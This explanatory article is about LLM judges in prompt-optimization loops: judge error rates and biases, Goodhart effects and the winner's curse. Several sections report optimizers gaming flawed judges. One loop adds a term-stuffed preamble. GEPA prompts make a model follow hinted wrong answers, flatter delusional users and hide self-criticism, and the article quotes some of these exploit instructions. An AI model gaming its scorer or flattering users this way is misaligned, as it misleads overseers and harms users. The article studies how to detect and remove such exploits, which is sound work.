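The exact match rate is 183 out of 200, or 91.5%, which is lower than the 92.5% a judge would score by passing every reply. The sensitivity is 97%, but the specificity is only 20%, because the judge passed 12 of the 15 bad replies. Chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.925 + 0.04 × 0.075, or 0.891, which makes kappa about 0.22. This judge would be of little use to an optimizer, because five of the eight replies it failed are good and it missed most of the bad ones.

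The numbers in this example are realistic. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had graded the feedback from six of those models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most bad feedback, 53.5%, but also had the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. The models are old and the task is narrow, so the exact rates won't apply elsewhere, but the arithmetic applies wherever most outputs are good.

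Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it depends on the mix of verdicts as well as on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges across several benchmarks. On average, their kappa was 39 points below their exact match rate on one benchmark and 10 points below on another. When one verdict is very rare, kappa can fall to zero even though the judge and the people almost always agree. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a paper on coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation and about zero on two others. The paper attributes such low values mainly to how rare those violations were.

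For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging sensitivity and specificity. The support company's judge would get 59%, while a judge that passed every reply would get 50%. Reporting both rates is better still, because they show which kind of mistake the judge makes and can be used to correct its score, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. But a specificity based on 15 bad replies is very uncertain. With 3 of the 15 caught, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%.

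### Errors in contract and code review

These measures show how often a judge is wrong, but not what it gets wrong. Wahi gives unusually detailed examples from several months of running loops at work. His report covers ten sets of test cases, which he calls suites. Nine contain contracts and other business documents, and one contains code.

For the code suite, a judge rated 54 directories of source code from 1 to 5. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of these. Wahi tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to score the other 39. As he acknowledges, agreement on this suite therefore mostly measures how closely the judge matches another model.

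The report has other limits. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, and every model comes from one family. Each pass rate comes from a single run, although repeating a run usually changed the result by at most one case. The systems are internal, so nobody outside can repeat the work. Wahi collected the failures as he came across them, so his list is good evidence that these errors happen in practice, but it doesn't show how common each one is.

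The judge can be too lenient toward work that looks tidy. One backend service reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, so the service would eventually crash. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1. Another piece of code contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive. It had identified the relevant code but drawn the wrong conclusion, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

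Judges can also misjudge which fault matters most. One contract clause set an initial term of 36 months with automatic renewal, which broke the company's rules, and also contained a stray semicolon. The target model flagged the term, but the judge failed the answer because it hadn't flagged the fragment with the semicolon. In another case, the target model and the human reviewer both rejected a revenue target in a services agreement, the model because the contractor couldn't control revenue and the reviewer because it was the wrong type of contract for such a target. The judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked an expected phrase.

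A judge can be too strict on one criterion and too lenient on another within the same task. Granqvist and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with the majority vote of five chemistry experts on 30 questions. The model was stricter in all seven disagreements about completeness and more lenient in all four about clear structure. It rated an error message as clearly structured because the criterion concerned only presentation. An overall agreement rate would combine these opposite errors into one number.

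Researchers have also produced such errors on purpose, by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. Padding an answer with irrelevant text swayed the small Qwen3 judge in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* 55% of the time, and the MiniMax judges about 13% of the time. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for 12 biases, including those favoring confident wording, attractive formatting and claims of authority. Strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained susceptible to several. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists another bias, overlooking faulty reasoning when the final result is correct, which matters for work done in steps.

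### Preference for related outputs

A judge may also favor its own text or text from a model in the same family. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the higher scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the judge's scores with trusted judgments of the same answers.

Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, this same-family advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, although no judge rated its own answers. Accounting for human verdicts on answer quality didn't shrink it. A simpler comparison between how a judge treats its own family and how it treats the others made Qwen seem the most biased and Yi hardly biased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best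 and Yi's the worst.

Familiar wording may partly explain why judges prefer answers from related models. On average, each word in a related model's answer was about twice as predictable to the judge as a word in an unrelated model's answer. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

Pombal and colleagues measured how often judges marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it. They divided each judge's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on these problems, so its high ratio comes from relatively few errors. Favoritism may not be the cause, because a model that misunderstands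 a problem when writing code could misunderstand it the same way when judging that code. On simple writing instructions, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no measurable family preference in any of three models once the human scores for the same answers are subtracted. A project has to measure whether its own judge has this bias, and how strongly.

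A judge's preference for writing like its own matters less in a loop than you would expect from these numbers. The incumbent's and candidate's outputs usually come from the same target model, so a constant preference raises both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged. The preference can still distort the choice if the candidate uses a different model for one step, or if its new instructions and examples make the outputs read more like the judge's own writing.

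Using several judges helps somewhat. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five models from different families, self-preference fell but didn't disappear. Votes add little when the judges make the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the bad feedback. When four votes were enough to reject a piece of feedback, the panel caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the good feedback. They needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

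### Six rounds of tuning a judge

A project that finds errors like these can try to correct them in the judge's prompt. Wahi did this for the code judge with a second loop, which compared the judge's scores with the reference scores, analyzed the differences and revised the prompt. He reports six rounds on the 54 directories:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Exact match rate | Mean absolute error |
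|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting criteria | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum score for code with memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum score for code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rewriting the criteria in rounds 2 to 5 didn't raise agreement. In round 6 Wahi kept the criteria the same and only had the judge give its reasons before the score. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, so a score that comes first can't depend on the reasons that follow, and the model tends to write reasons that justify that score.

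Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 points in the last round, but measures it from round 5, the worst of the six. With the final prompt, the judge matched three more of the 54 directories than with the starting prompt, a difference that chance could easily produce. The fall in mean absolute error makes a real improvement more likely, and putting the reasons first has almost no downside. But the results are too uncertain to show that rewriting criteria doesn't work in general, or to rule out that one of the earlier changes helped a little.

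With the final prompt, the judge matched the human scores on 80% of the directories used for tuning, compared with 51.9% agreement across the whole suite. Wahi gives the size of the tuning subset as 15 directories in one place and 10 in another. If it was 15, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39 (41%). If it was 10, it matched 8 of those and 20 of the other 44 (45%). Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, meaning that the prompt had become too specific to the tuning directories. That is probably part of it, but engineers had scored the tuning directories and a model had scored the rest, so the judge might also have agreed better with the engineers than with the model.

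### Tuning on human labels elsewhere

Three other projects report that tuning a judge on human labels does help. In the smallest, Granqvist and colleagues added examples from 20 expert-graded questions to the prompt of their drug-discovery judge and tested it on 10 others. Average alignment with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Each question has four scores, and the measure gives half credit when the judge is one step away from the experts, so the rise amounts to about five of the 40 scores moving one step closer. The result is promising, but ten questions are too few to show that the improvement would hold on new ones.

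Zhen and colleagues studied which items people should label. Their method has the judge score each item at several randomness settings and in several paraphrased versions, and uses the variation in scores to measure the judge's uncertainty. It then selects uncertain items that cover different topics. People score these items, and a model revises the judge's prompt to fix disagreements between their scores and the judge's. The researchers tested the method on news summaries and replies from a health-coaching assistant. Most of the improvement came within five rounds, after people had labeled 16% of the training items. Other ways of choosing items needed 32% to 50% to reach similar accuracy.

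The results are more convincing than a single small test because they are averages of five runs and the trend was similar with four different models. But in some experiments the error on test items rose again in later rounds, as the prompt became too specific to the labeled items. Zhen and colleagues recommend stopping early. A project would need a separate selection set for the judge's prompt to know when to stop.

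The largest test is in *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026), where a judge rated 500 turns of conversation between shoppers and a chatbot. The judge's prompt was revised up to six times during the test, using the human scores collected so far. In one experiment, the type of conversation changed abruptly after turn 214. One method rewrote only the scoring criteria. With GPT-5.4 Nano as the judge, its mean absolute error just before the change was 0.38 on a five-point scale, 54% lower than with the original prompt. Just after the change, the error was 0.67, 8% higher than with the original prompt. After further revisions, it fell to 0.48, 32% lower than with the original prompt.

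Before the change, rewriting the criteria clearly helped in Kleinkop and colleagues' test, unlike in Wahi's rounds. They had hundreds of human scores and used a small judge model, which may have had more room to improve. Their test used only one dataset, with three runs per condition, and the judge immediately received an accurate human score for every turn, which few companies could provide. Another method, adding worked examples to the prompt, was steadier. With Gemma 4 as the judge, its error stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 throughout.

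A drop like the one after turn 214 could also happen in a self-improving pipeline. The outputs change every time the loop accepts a candidate, so a judge tuned on replies from the starting pipeline later has to grade replies of a different kind. It may agree with people less by then, and the only way to find out is to collect new human grades on the later outputs.

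## How the loop learns to please the judge

The loop keeps changes that raise the judge score, so the pipeline's outputs move toward whatever the judge passes, including bad outputs that it passes by mistake. *Judge exploitation* is a change that raises the judge score but leaves task performance the same or makes it worse. Researchers more often call it reward hacking, a term from the training of model weights.

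### Random errors and errors with a direction

The judge score depends on the true pass rate, here called p, and on the judge's two kinds of error:

> judge score = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)

The first part counts the good outputs that the judge passes. The second counts the bad outputs that it passes by mistake. Suppose the support company's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and staff would pass 60% of the starting pipeline's replies. The judge score is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 66%. After the loop it is 84%, and at least two different histories lead to that number:

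| | True pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 60% | 90% | 70% | 66% |
| Final version, better replies | 90% | 90% | 70% | 84% |
| Final version, exploited judge | 60% | 90% | 25% | 84% |

In the second row, the judge's error rates are unchanged, so a better pipeline gets a higher score, although each point of real gain raises the score by only 0.6 points. In the third row, the replies are no better, but the bad ones have changed so that the judge passes most of them.

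Purely random errors can't produce the third row. If the judge reversed one verdict in ten at random, no instruction to the target model could make the favorable reversals more common. Real gains would look smaller and candidates would win by luck more often, but the loop would still tend toward better replies. When the judge's errors consistently favor one kind of reply, however, the target model can be instructed to produce that kind. If the judge tends to pass replies that sound confident, for example, one instruction can make every reply sound confident. This is why Wahi considers his code judge's leniency toward tidy-looking work more dangerous in a loop than in a single evaluation.

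The loop keeps whatever edits score well, so the optimizer can exploit the judge without any intent to do so. It tends to find the easier edits first. An edit that corrects answers to delivery questions has to supply a missing step or fact, and it may help with only some of the emails, whereas a one-line instruction to sound confident affects every reply.

### Explanations in the judge's own vocabulary

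Wahi saw this happen in a contract-review loop where a program checked the target model's decision on each clause and a judge model compared the target's explanation with the human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the target model became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

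Nobody had told the optimizer to use the words the judge scored highly. Most of Wahi's suites have too few cases to produce both percentages, so the two runs probably scored different numbers of cases. The rise is still too large to be mainly luck. The separate score for the decisions, which the judge didn't influence, exposed the problem. To a project that recorded only the judge's verdict on the explanations, this would have looked like the best result so far.

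### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Wahi restates the law for these loops, writing that if the optimizer can learn what raises the score, and raising it is easier than doing the task, the loop tends to raise the score instead.

The best-known study of this effect in language models is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). It examines training a model's weights against a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an output. As training continues, the predicted score keeps rising, but true quality first improves and then gets worse. In 2024, two papers by Pan and colleagues showed that models can also exploit a score when their weights stay fixed, through feedback loops and repeated revision of their own work. In one experiment,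 a model graded and revised essays, and its grades moved away from human grades.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a follow-up to his field report, constructs a small example in which every number can be computed exactly. A model produces five kinds of output:

| Kind | Share of outputs | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
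| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The judge is nearly right about A, B and C, which make up 96% of the outputs. A check against human grades on a random sample would make it look excellent, because 200 outputs would include about seven of kind D and one of kind E. Now suppose the system draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest judge score:

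| Outputs to choose from | Average judge score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selecting the output the judge scores highest out of eight more than doubles the quality. With 100 outputs, the selected one is usually a D or an E, and its average quality is slightly worse than that of a random output. The judge score keeps rising as the number of outputs increases, so it doesn't show when to stop.

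This pattern doesn't always occur. In a second version of the example, the judge overrates kind A, which is worthless and very common, and quality falls as soon as there is more than one output to choose from. A judge that overrated every output by the same amount would do no harm. The example is also about choosing between single outputs, whereas a prompt loop chooses between prompts and tries far fewer of them. But the optimizer reads the results and uses them to guide its next attempt, so it can reach a rare kind of output in fewer tries than random draws would take.

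### How many verdicts it takes to learn a judge

*Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly an optimizer can learn what a judge rewards. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scores poems against a hidden list of stylistic features. The optimizer writes a prompt, a small model (Claude Haiku 4.5) uses it to write poems, and the optimizer sees their scores. Only a fixed number of poems can be scored. At the end, the optimizer submits one prompt, which the researchers test on new topics.

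The five hidden lists differ in difficulty, so Girit and colleagues put the results on a common scale:

> normalized score = (S − S_blind) / (S_visible − S_blind)

S is the average judge score of the final prompt. S_blind is the score with no guidance about style, and S_visible is the score when the prompt's author can read the hidden list. A result of 0 means the optimizer learned nothing useful, and 1 means it did as well as if it had read the list.

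In one run, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of 1,000 labels for the hardest of the five judges, whose list follows the style of John Milton. It began with a generic prompt for a skilled poet, which scored 3.3. It then tried several broad styles, looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, added them one at a time, and removed some to see whether they mattered. The final prompt scored 6.19 on new topics, closing 91% of the gap. The batches in the published record total 478 poems, less than half the budget. After about 210 of them, a batch of 15 had already averaged 6.53, though a batch that small may have scored high by chance.

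This is a single run, and the task suits the optimizer because the judge gives partial credit for each feature. Across the five judges, scores generally rose with the number of labels. Fable 5 did better than the other three optimizers on small budgets but did not improve further with the largest budget, where its score was close to Opus 4.6's.

Pleasing the judge is the whole task here, so learning its preferences isn't exploitation. But an optimizer that finds a judge's stylistic preferences this way could also find its mistakes. A loop that scores 20 candidates on 200 items produces 4,000 verdicts, far more than Fable 5 used. An ordinary loop reveals less per verdict if the optimizer sees only an overall score for the selection set, but more if the judge also explains its verdicts on the feedback set, as in many loops.

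### GEPA on scores with known flaws

The most direct experiment on exploitation in prompt loops comes from Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They ran GEPA, the method that rewrites prompts after reading failures, on three tasks whose scores contained a flaw they had chosen in advance:

- **Hinted questions.** The target model answers multiple-choice questions. Half of them contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a block of metadata with an answer in it, and on those the score rewards the hinted answer. On the rest it rewards the correct one. There are six types of hint, tested separately.
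- **Sycophancy.** A simulated user asks whether a delusional idea is true, for example whether the new streetlights are there to watch them. Summaries of earlier chats show that the user either trusts AI blindly or is skeptical of it. With trusting users, the score rewards agreement. With skeptical ones, it rewards sensible behavior such as offering a more realistic explanation.
- **Word chains.** The target model connects two words through a chain of common phrases and then lists reasons why each link might be invalid. The judge reads the whole response, including the self-criticism, so an honest list of weaknesses can lower the score.

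The word-chain task is closest to a normal loop, because the judge is meant to measure the right thing, but the output sways it. In the other two tasks, the score explicitly rewards the wrong behavior for half the inputs.

The target model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were each the optimizer in three runs per setting, with a limit of 1,000 scored outputs per run. GPT-5 Mini judged sycophancy and word chains, while a program checked the multiple-choice answers.

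Biddulph and Carroll measured exploitation by counting how often the target model used the exploit on test items where it was possible. Using the exploit meant giving the hinted wrong answer, agreeing with a trusting user's delusion (at least 6 out of 10 on a scale of agreement), or failing to give any genuine self-criticism. They also defined a "true reward" from 0 to 1 to measure the behavior they wanted. For the questions, it is the share of correct answers. For sycophancy, it is the score under the sensible criteria, applied to every user. For word chains, it is the average of the judge's score for the chain with all commentary removed and a score for whether the response criticizes itself honestly.

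GEPA generally increased exploitation and lowered the true reward. The prompts with the highest scores show how far this can go:

| Task | Score GEPA optimized | True reward | Exploit used where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions (best prompt for each hint type) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 94% to 100% |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These are the extreme cases. Across the word-chain runs, the target model used the exploit 47% of the time on average, and the true reward averaged 0.39. The true reward fell partly because of how it is defined, since a model that always takes the hint gets half the questions wrong, and a word-chain response without self-criticism loses half the available points.

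In three of the four versions of the experiment, including those that produced all the results above, Biddulph and Carroll instructed the optimizer to write strategies that maximize the score, whether or not they were exploits, and explained that this would help to find flaws in the scoring. They added this because the optimizer models seemed reluctant to suggest exploits, probably because of their safety training. In two of the versions, they also showed the optimizer high-scoring responses from a model trained on the same flawed score, and several of the prompts in the table come from these versions.

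Without the instruction to look for exploits, GEPA still learned to follow the hints, but it found the subtler exploits much less often. For sycophancy and word chains, only one run out of nine in each reached an exploitation rate above 60%. These runs are the better guide to an ordinary loop, in which nobody asks for exploits. They suggest that current optimizers readily use an obvious flaw but usually miss a less obvious one within 1,000 scored outputs. However, the optimizer received only scores in these runs. Written feedback from the judge, such as "the response admits that the second link is weak", would have revealed the word-chain exploit directly.

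### Reading the prompt and deleting the exploit

A loop that changes only text leaves a record that people can read. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, an online post about an earlier version of this work, argues that any strategy GEPA learns has to be stated in the prompt. Many of the prompts state it bluntly. The best one for word chains tells the target model to call every link valid and adds, "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." The one for sycophancy sorts users into believers and skeptics and forbids the model to question a believer's idea.

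To test this more systematically, Biddulph and Carroll had GPT-5 read the prompts and decide whether each one stated the exploit. GPT-5 also judged whether responses used an exploit. Two people labeled a sample of both kinds of decision, and GPT-5 agreed with them 88% of the time. Prompts that caused frequent exploitation usually stated the exploit, and did so more often than the written reasoning of models whose weights had been trained on the same flawed scores.

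But this result depends partly on the instruction to look for exploits, which makes the optimizer more likely to write them down. Among word-chain prompts with exploitation rates above 60%, GPT-5 recognized the exploit in 93% of cases when the optimizer had that instruction, and in 32% in the one run without it. A single run is weak evidence, but no other run shows how readable word-chain exploits are when the optimizer isn't told to look for them.

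Once someone has found the offending instructions, they can delete them. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro do this in place of a human editor, working from a description of the exploit. Deletion lowered the score that GEPA had optimized, but it also reduced exploitation and raised the true reward. From one sycophancy prompt, Gemini removed the instructions for sorting users and agreeing with believers. The remaining instructions, to reject such ideas kindly and recommend professional help, now applied to everyone. One of the prompts for hinted questions shrank to a single instruction about the format of the answer, because it had contained little else of use.

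The editor has to know what to look for. In a further test, Gemini received only a general definition of exploiting a score. The results hardly changed for hinted questions and sycophancy, but for word chains most of the benefit disappeared:

| Word-chain prompts | True reward | Exploit used |
|---|---|---|
| As GEPA wrote them | 0.39 | 47% |
| After deletion, exploit described | 0.49 | 25% |
| After deletion, general definition only | 0.41 | 43% |

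Gemini left instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" in the prompt. These look harmless unless the reader knows that every user asks for a critique. A person who knows the task would probably have noticed the problem, so whoever reviews the prompt should also read some typical inputs.

Careful deletion doesn't remove every exploit, because a prompt can encourage one without describing it. After Gemini removed the main instruction from one sycophancy prompt, a remaining line still told the target model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the model kept supporting delusions with pseudoscience. In an early version of the word-chain task, some prompts banned weak links but required chains of exactly three words. The target model used a weak link to reach three words and didn't mention that it was weak.

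Reading the prompt also can't reveal a fault that the target model already had, so someone has to read the outputs to find it. In that early version, Qwen rarely criticized its own answers, whatever the prompt said. The judge rewarded this fault, but GEPA didn't need to add an instruction discouraging self-criticism to get the reward.

Long prompts make the reviewer's job harder, because many of their instructions have no effect on the score. Biddulph and Carroll had a model propose passages to cut and tested each shortened prompt. They could remove more than half the text while keeping at least 95% of the score, and the exploits remained as visible as before. Once an exploit is known, the scoring can also be repaired. For word chains, the judge could read the chain without the commentary, as it already does for the true reward. This would remove the reason to hide weaknesses, but it wouldn't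 address exploits that nobody has found yet.

### A judge that can't pick the better output

A loop can also fail without anything exploiting the judge, because the judge can't tell which of two similar outputs is better. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested this on converting pictures of tables into HTML. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite writes a first version. The same model, now as judge, compares the HTML with the picture, gives a score from 0 to 100 and lists errors. The model then returns to its writing role and revises the HTML, and the cycle repeats until there are eight versions. This loop revises single outputs instead of a prompt, but it depends on the judge in the same way.

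Outside the loop, a program compares each version with the correct table and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. On 476 tables from financial reports, average similarity fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last. On 272 tables from more varied documents, the average hardly changed because gains and losses canceled out.

Always picking the best of the eight versions would have raised average similarity by 0.019 on the financial tables and 0.026 on the varied documents. Picking by judge score gave worse results on the financial tables than keeping the first version. On the varied documents, it achieved between 20% and 28% of the possible gain, depending on how Kim broke ties.

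Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge gave two different versions of a financial table the same score 49% of the time, and 42% of the time even when their similarity to the correct table differed by at least 0.05. Scores also changed when Kim repeated the same request. GPT and Claude judges tied less often, but their rankings were no closer to the program's, and comparing two versions directly did no better than choosing at random.

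Requiring a larger lead before accepting a revision didn't solve the problem either. On the financial tables, no required lead did better than keeping the first version, and the strictest rules rejected every revision. On the varied documents, requiring a 20-point lead achieved 44.5% of the possible gain, but Kim chose that threshold after seeing the results.

Earlier studies that Kim cites found that LLM judges can evaluate extracted tables well, at least when they can see the correct table. Inside the loop, the judge doesn't have the correct table and has to rank versions that differ only slightly. In an experiment by Landesberg (2026), which Kim also cites, a judge's scores had a respectable correlation of 0.47 with true quality across all outputs. But when the same judge had to choose the best of several answers to one prompt, it achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. Having the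 judge compare answers directly raised this to 61%, so the form of the verdict mattered there, unlike in Kim's test.

Kim's results don't show that the judge's comments caused the damage. On 99 financial tables, the average loss was the same when the model received only a general request to improve its work. Adding an instruction to preserve the table's structure reduced severe losses on the full set from 3.6% of tables to 0.8%. The average loss did not reappear in later reruns. Some of the damage may not matter to readers, because the program requires the dataset's formatting conventions. Nobody asked people which versions they preferred.

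A prompt loop can work with a less accurate judge because it averages verdicts over many items, so random mistakes partly cancel. Kim's findings matter most for small comparisons, such as GEPA's three-item test, and for late rounds in which the candidates are nearly equal. Averaging doesn't help if the mistakes consistently favor the same kind of output. In some of the tables that got worse, the judge objected to correctly placed section labels, and the model turned them into wide headers. The same model did the judging and the revising, so both roles probably shared the preference for wide headers.

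### Scoring the result with other judges

If the loop has exploited a weakness in one judge, a judge from another model family may not share it. Wu and colleagues checked for this by having four other models regrade answers from the Prompt Duel Optimizer and its rival SPO, using ten randomly chosen prompts from each. The Prompt Duel Optimizer, which had led under Llama 3.3, also led under all four judges, although its lead under Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only half as large as under Llama 3.3.

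The lead should have disappeared if it had depended on a quirk of Llama's, but it didn't, so not every gain from an LLM judge is exploitation. Blinded volunteers also mostly agreed with Llama's ranking. The test was fairly demanding because the graders had reference answers, which left less room for style to sway them. But SPO also selects its prompts with a judge model. If both methods had come to exploit judges' preferences in the same way, both scores would be too high, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. Wu and colleagues warn that their optimizer may favor the judge's preferred style.

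Regrading also misses any weakness that the judges share. Judges from different families can all give higher scores for padding, confident wording or neat formatting, and an optimizer that exploits one of these will raise all their scores. The support company could have five judges regrade its new replies and get five higher scores even if the replies had only become longer.

Wahi's follow-up paper distinguishes rescoring the old inputs with a new judge from testing on new inputs with the same judge. Testing on new inputs can show that a prompt is overfitted to particular cases, but not that the judge is giving it undeserved high scores. Switching judges can expose those scores if the new judge doesn't make the same mistake, though it can miss overfitting. A project that uses both tests can still miss mistakes that all its judges share.

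A panel of judges inside the loop offers less protection than a separate judge at the end. With a panel, the optimizer doesn't gain much from one judge's quirk, but it can still gain from anything that most of the panel overrates. The separate judge is a useful check only if its scores never influence which candidate the loop keeps.

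## How choosing the best score on few items overstates progress

A loop can overstate its progress even when the scorer never makes a mistake. Suppose the support company's staff grade every reply correctly, but the loop has only 16 selection emails. The current prompt has a true pass rate of 60% and happens to pass 10 of the 16. The optimizer writes four new prompts that are equally good. Each changes a few replies, so the four prompts pass 9, 10, 8 and 12 emails. The loop keeps the last one and records a rise from 62.5% to 75%, although that prompt would still pass only 60% of new emails.

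When a pipeline scores several candidates on only a few items, the highest score is usually one that luck has raised. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It requires only a small selection set and more than one candidate, so it can occur even when the judge is good and no candidate exploits it.

### Deriving the winner's curse

Hu and Tang work out how large the effect is in one round of a loop. They treat each candidate's measured gain over the incumbent as a sum:

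> measured gain = true gain + shared error + private error

The true gain is the change in the pass rate over all real inputs. The shared error comes from comparing every candidate with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happened to score above its true pass rate on those items, every candidate's measured gain is too low by the same amount. This doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages to zero on fresh items. The private error differs for each candidate, so it affects which one wins.

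The derivation assumes that the true gains and the errors follow bell curves. It needs five quantities:

- **s** is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains, a measure of how much the candidates really differ.
- **e** is the standard deviation of the private error.
- **σ** is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round. Real differences and errors both contribute to it, so σ² = s² + e².
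- **h²** is the share of the measured variation that is real, so h² = s²/σ².
- **κ** depends only on the number of candidates. It is the average height of the largest of that many random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

On average, the winner's measured gain is σκ above the average of its round. Only the share h² of that lead is real, so its true lead is h²σκ. The rest is luck:

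> overstatement = σκ − h²σκ = (1 − h²)·σ·κ

Livestock breeders use the same reasoning. If a breeder selects the heaviest animals, their offspring exceed the herd's average weight by only the heritable share of the parents' extra weight, because the effects of good feeding and luck aren't inherited.

The private error shrinks as the selection set grows, because e² = v/n. Here n is the number of selection items, and v is half the per-item variance of the difference between two candidates' results. If two equally good candidates get different results on 15% of the items, v is 0.075. With that value, four candidates and a true spread s of 3 points, the formula gives:

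| Selection items | e (points) | σ (points) | h² | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 0.16 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| 64 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.43 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

A larger selection set here reduces the overstatement and helps the loop pick better candidates. The winner's true lead rises from 1.2 to 2.7 points, and perfect measurement would raise it only to 3.1. Trying more candidates on a small set mostly inflates the winner's score through luck. With 16 candidates and 16 items, the overstatement grows from 6.5 to 11.1 points, while the true lead grows from 1.2 to 2.1.

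The formula describes the best-scoring candidate before the acceptance rule decides whether to keep it. If most candidates are harmful, the rule adds to the bias. For example, if a single candidate is truly 7 points worse than the incumbent and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 7 points, the candidate looks better about 16% of the time. In those cases its measured gain averages nearly 4 points, so the loop overstates the change by an average of nearly 11 points.

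### How often a rewrite is harmful

Candidates are usually harmful. In some of their runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 held-out items as well as on the selection set. Besides Banking77, they used TREC, in which a model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they need, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each starting prompt was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question."

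On TREC, the first rewrite of such a prompt was better 75% to 100% of the time, which is unsurprising because the original contained so little instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task. On average, these later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. A stronger optimizer made little difference. When Qwen2.5 14B wrote the prompts for the much smaller 1.5B model on TREC, 9% of the later rewrites improved accuracy, and the average one lowered it by 11 points.

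Hu and Tang also checked the formula on these runs. They used some of the 600 items as a mock selection set, picked each round's winner on them, and measured its lead again on the remaining items. They repeated this for nine settings and for selection sets of 8 to 256 items. The share of the winner's lead that was real differed from the predicted share by 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the bell curve with the actual distribution of gains cut the error to 0.03, because a bell curve doesn't account for the few rewrites that failed catastrophically. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real. The predictions used values from the same runs, so the check confirms the form of the relationship but doesn't show that a project could forecast its own overstatement this well.

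### Whole runs on one selection set

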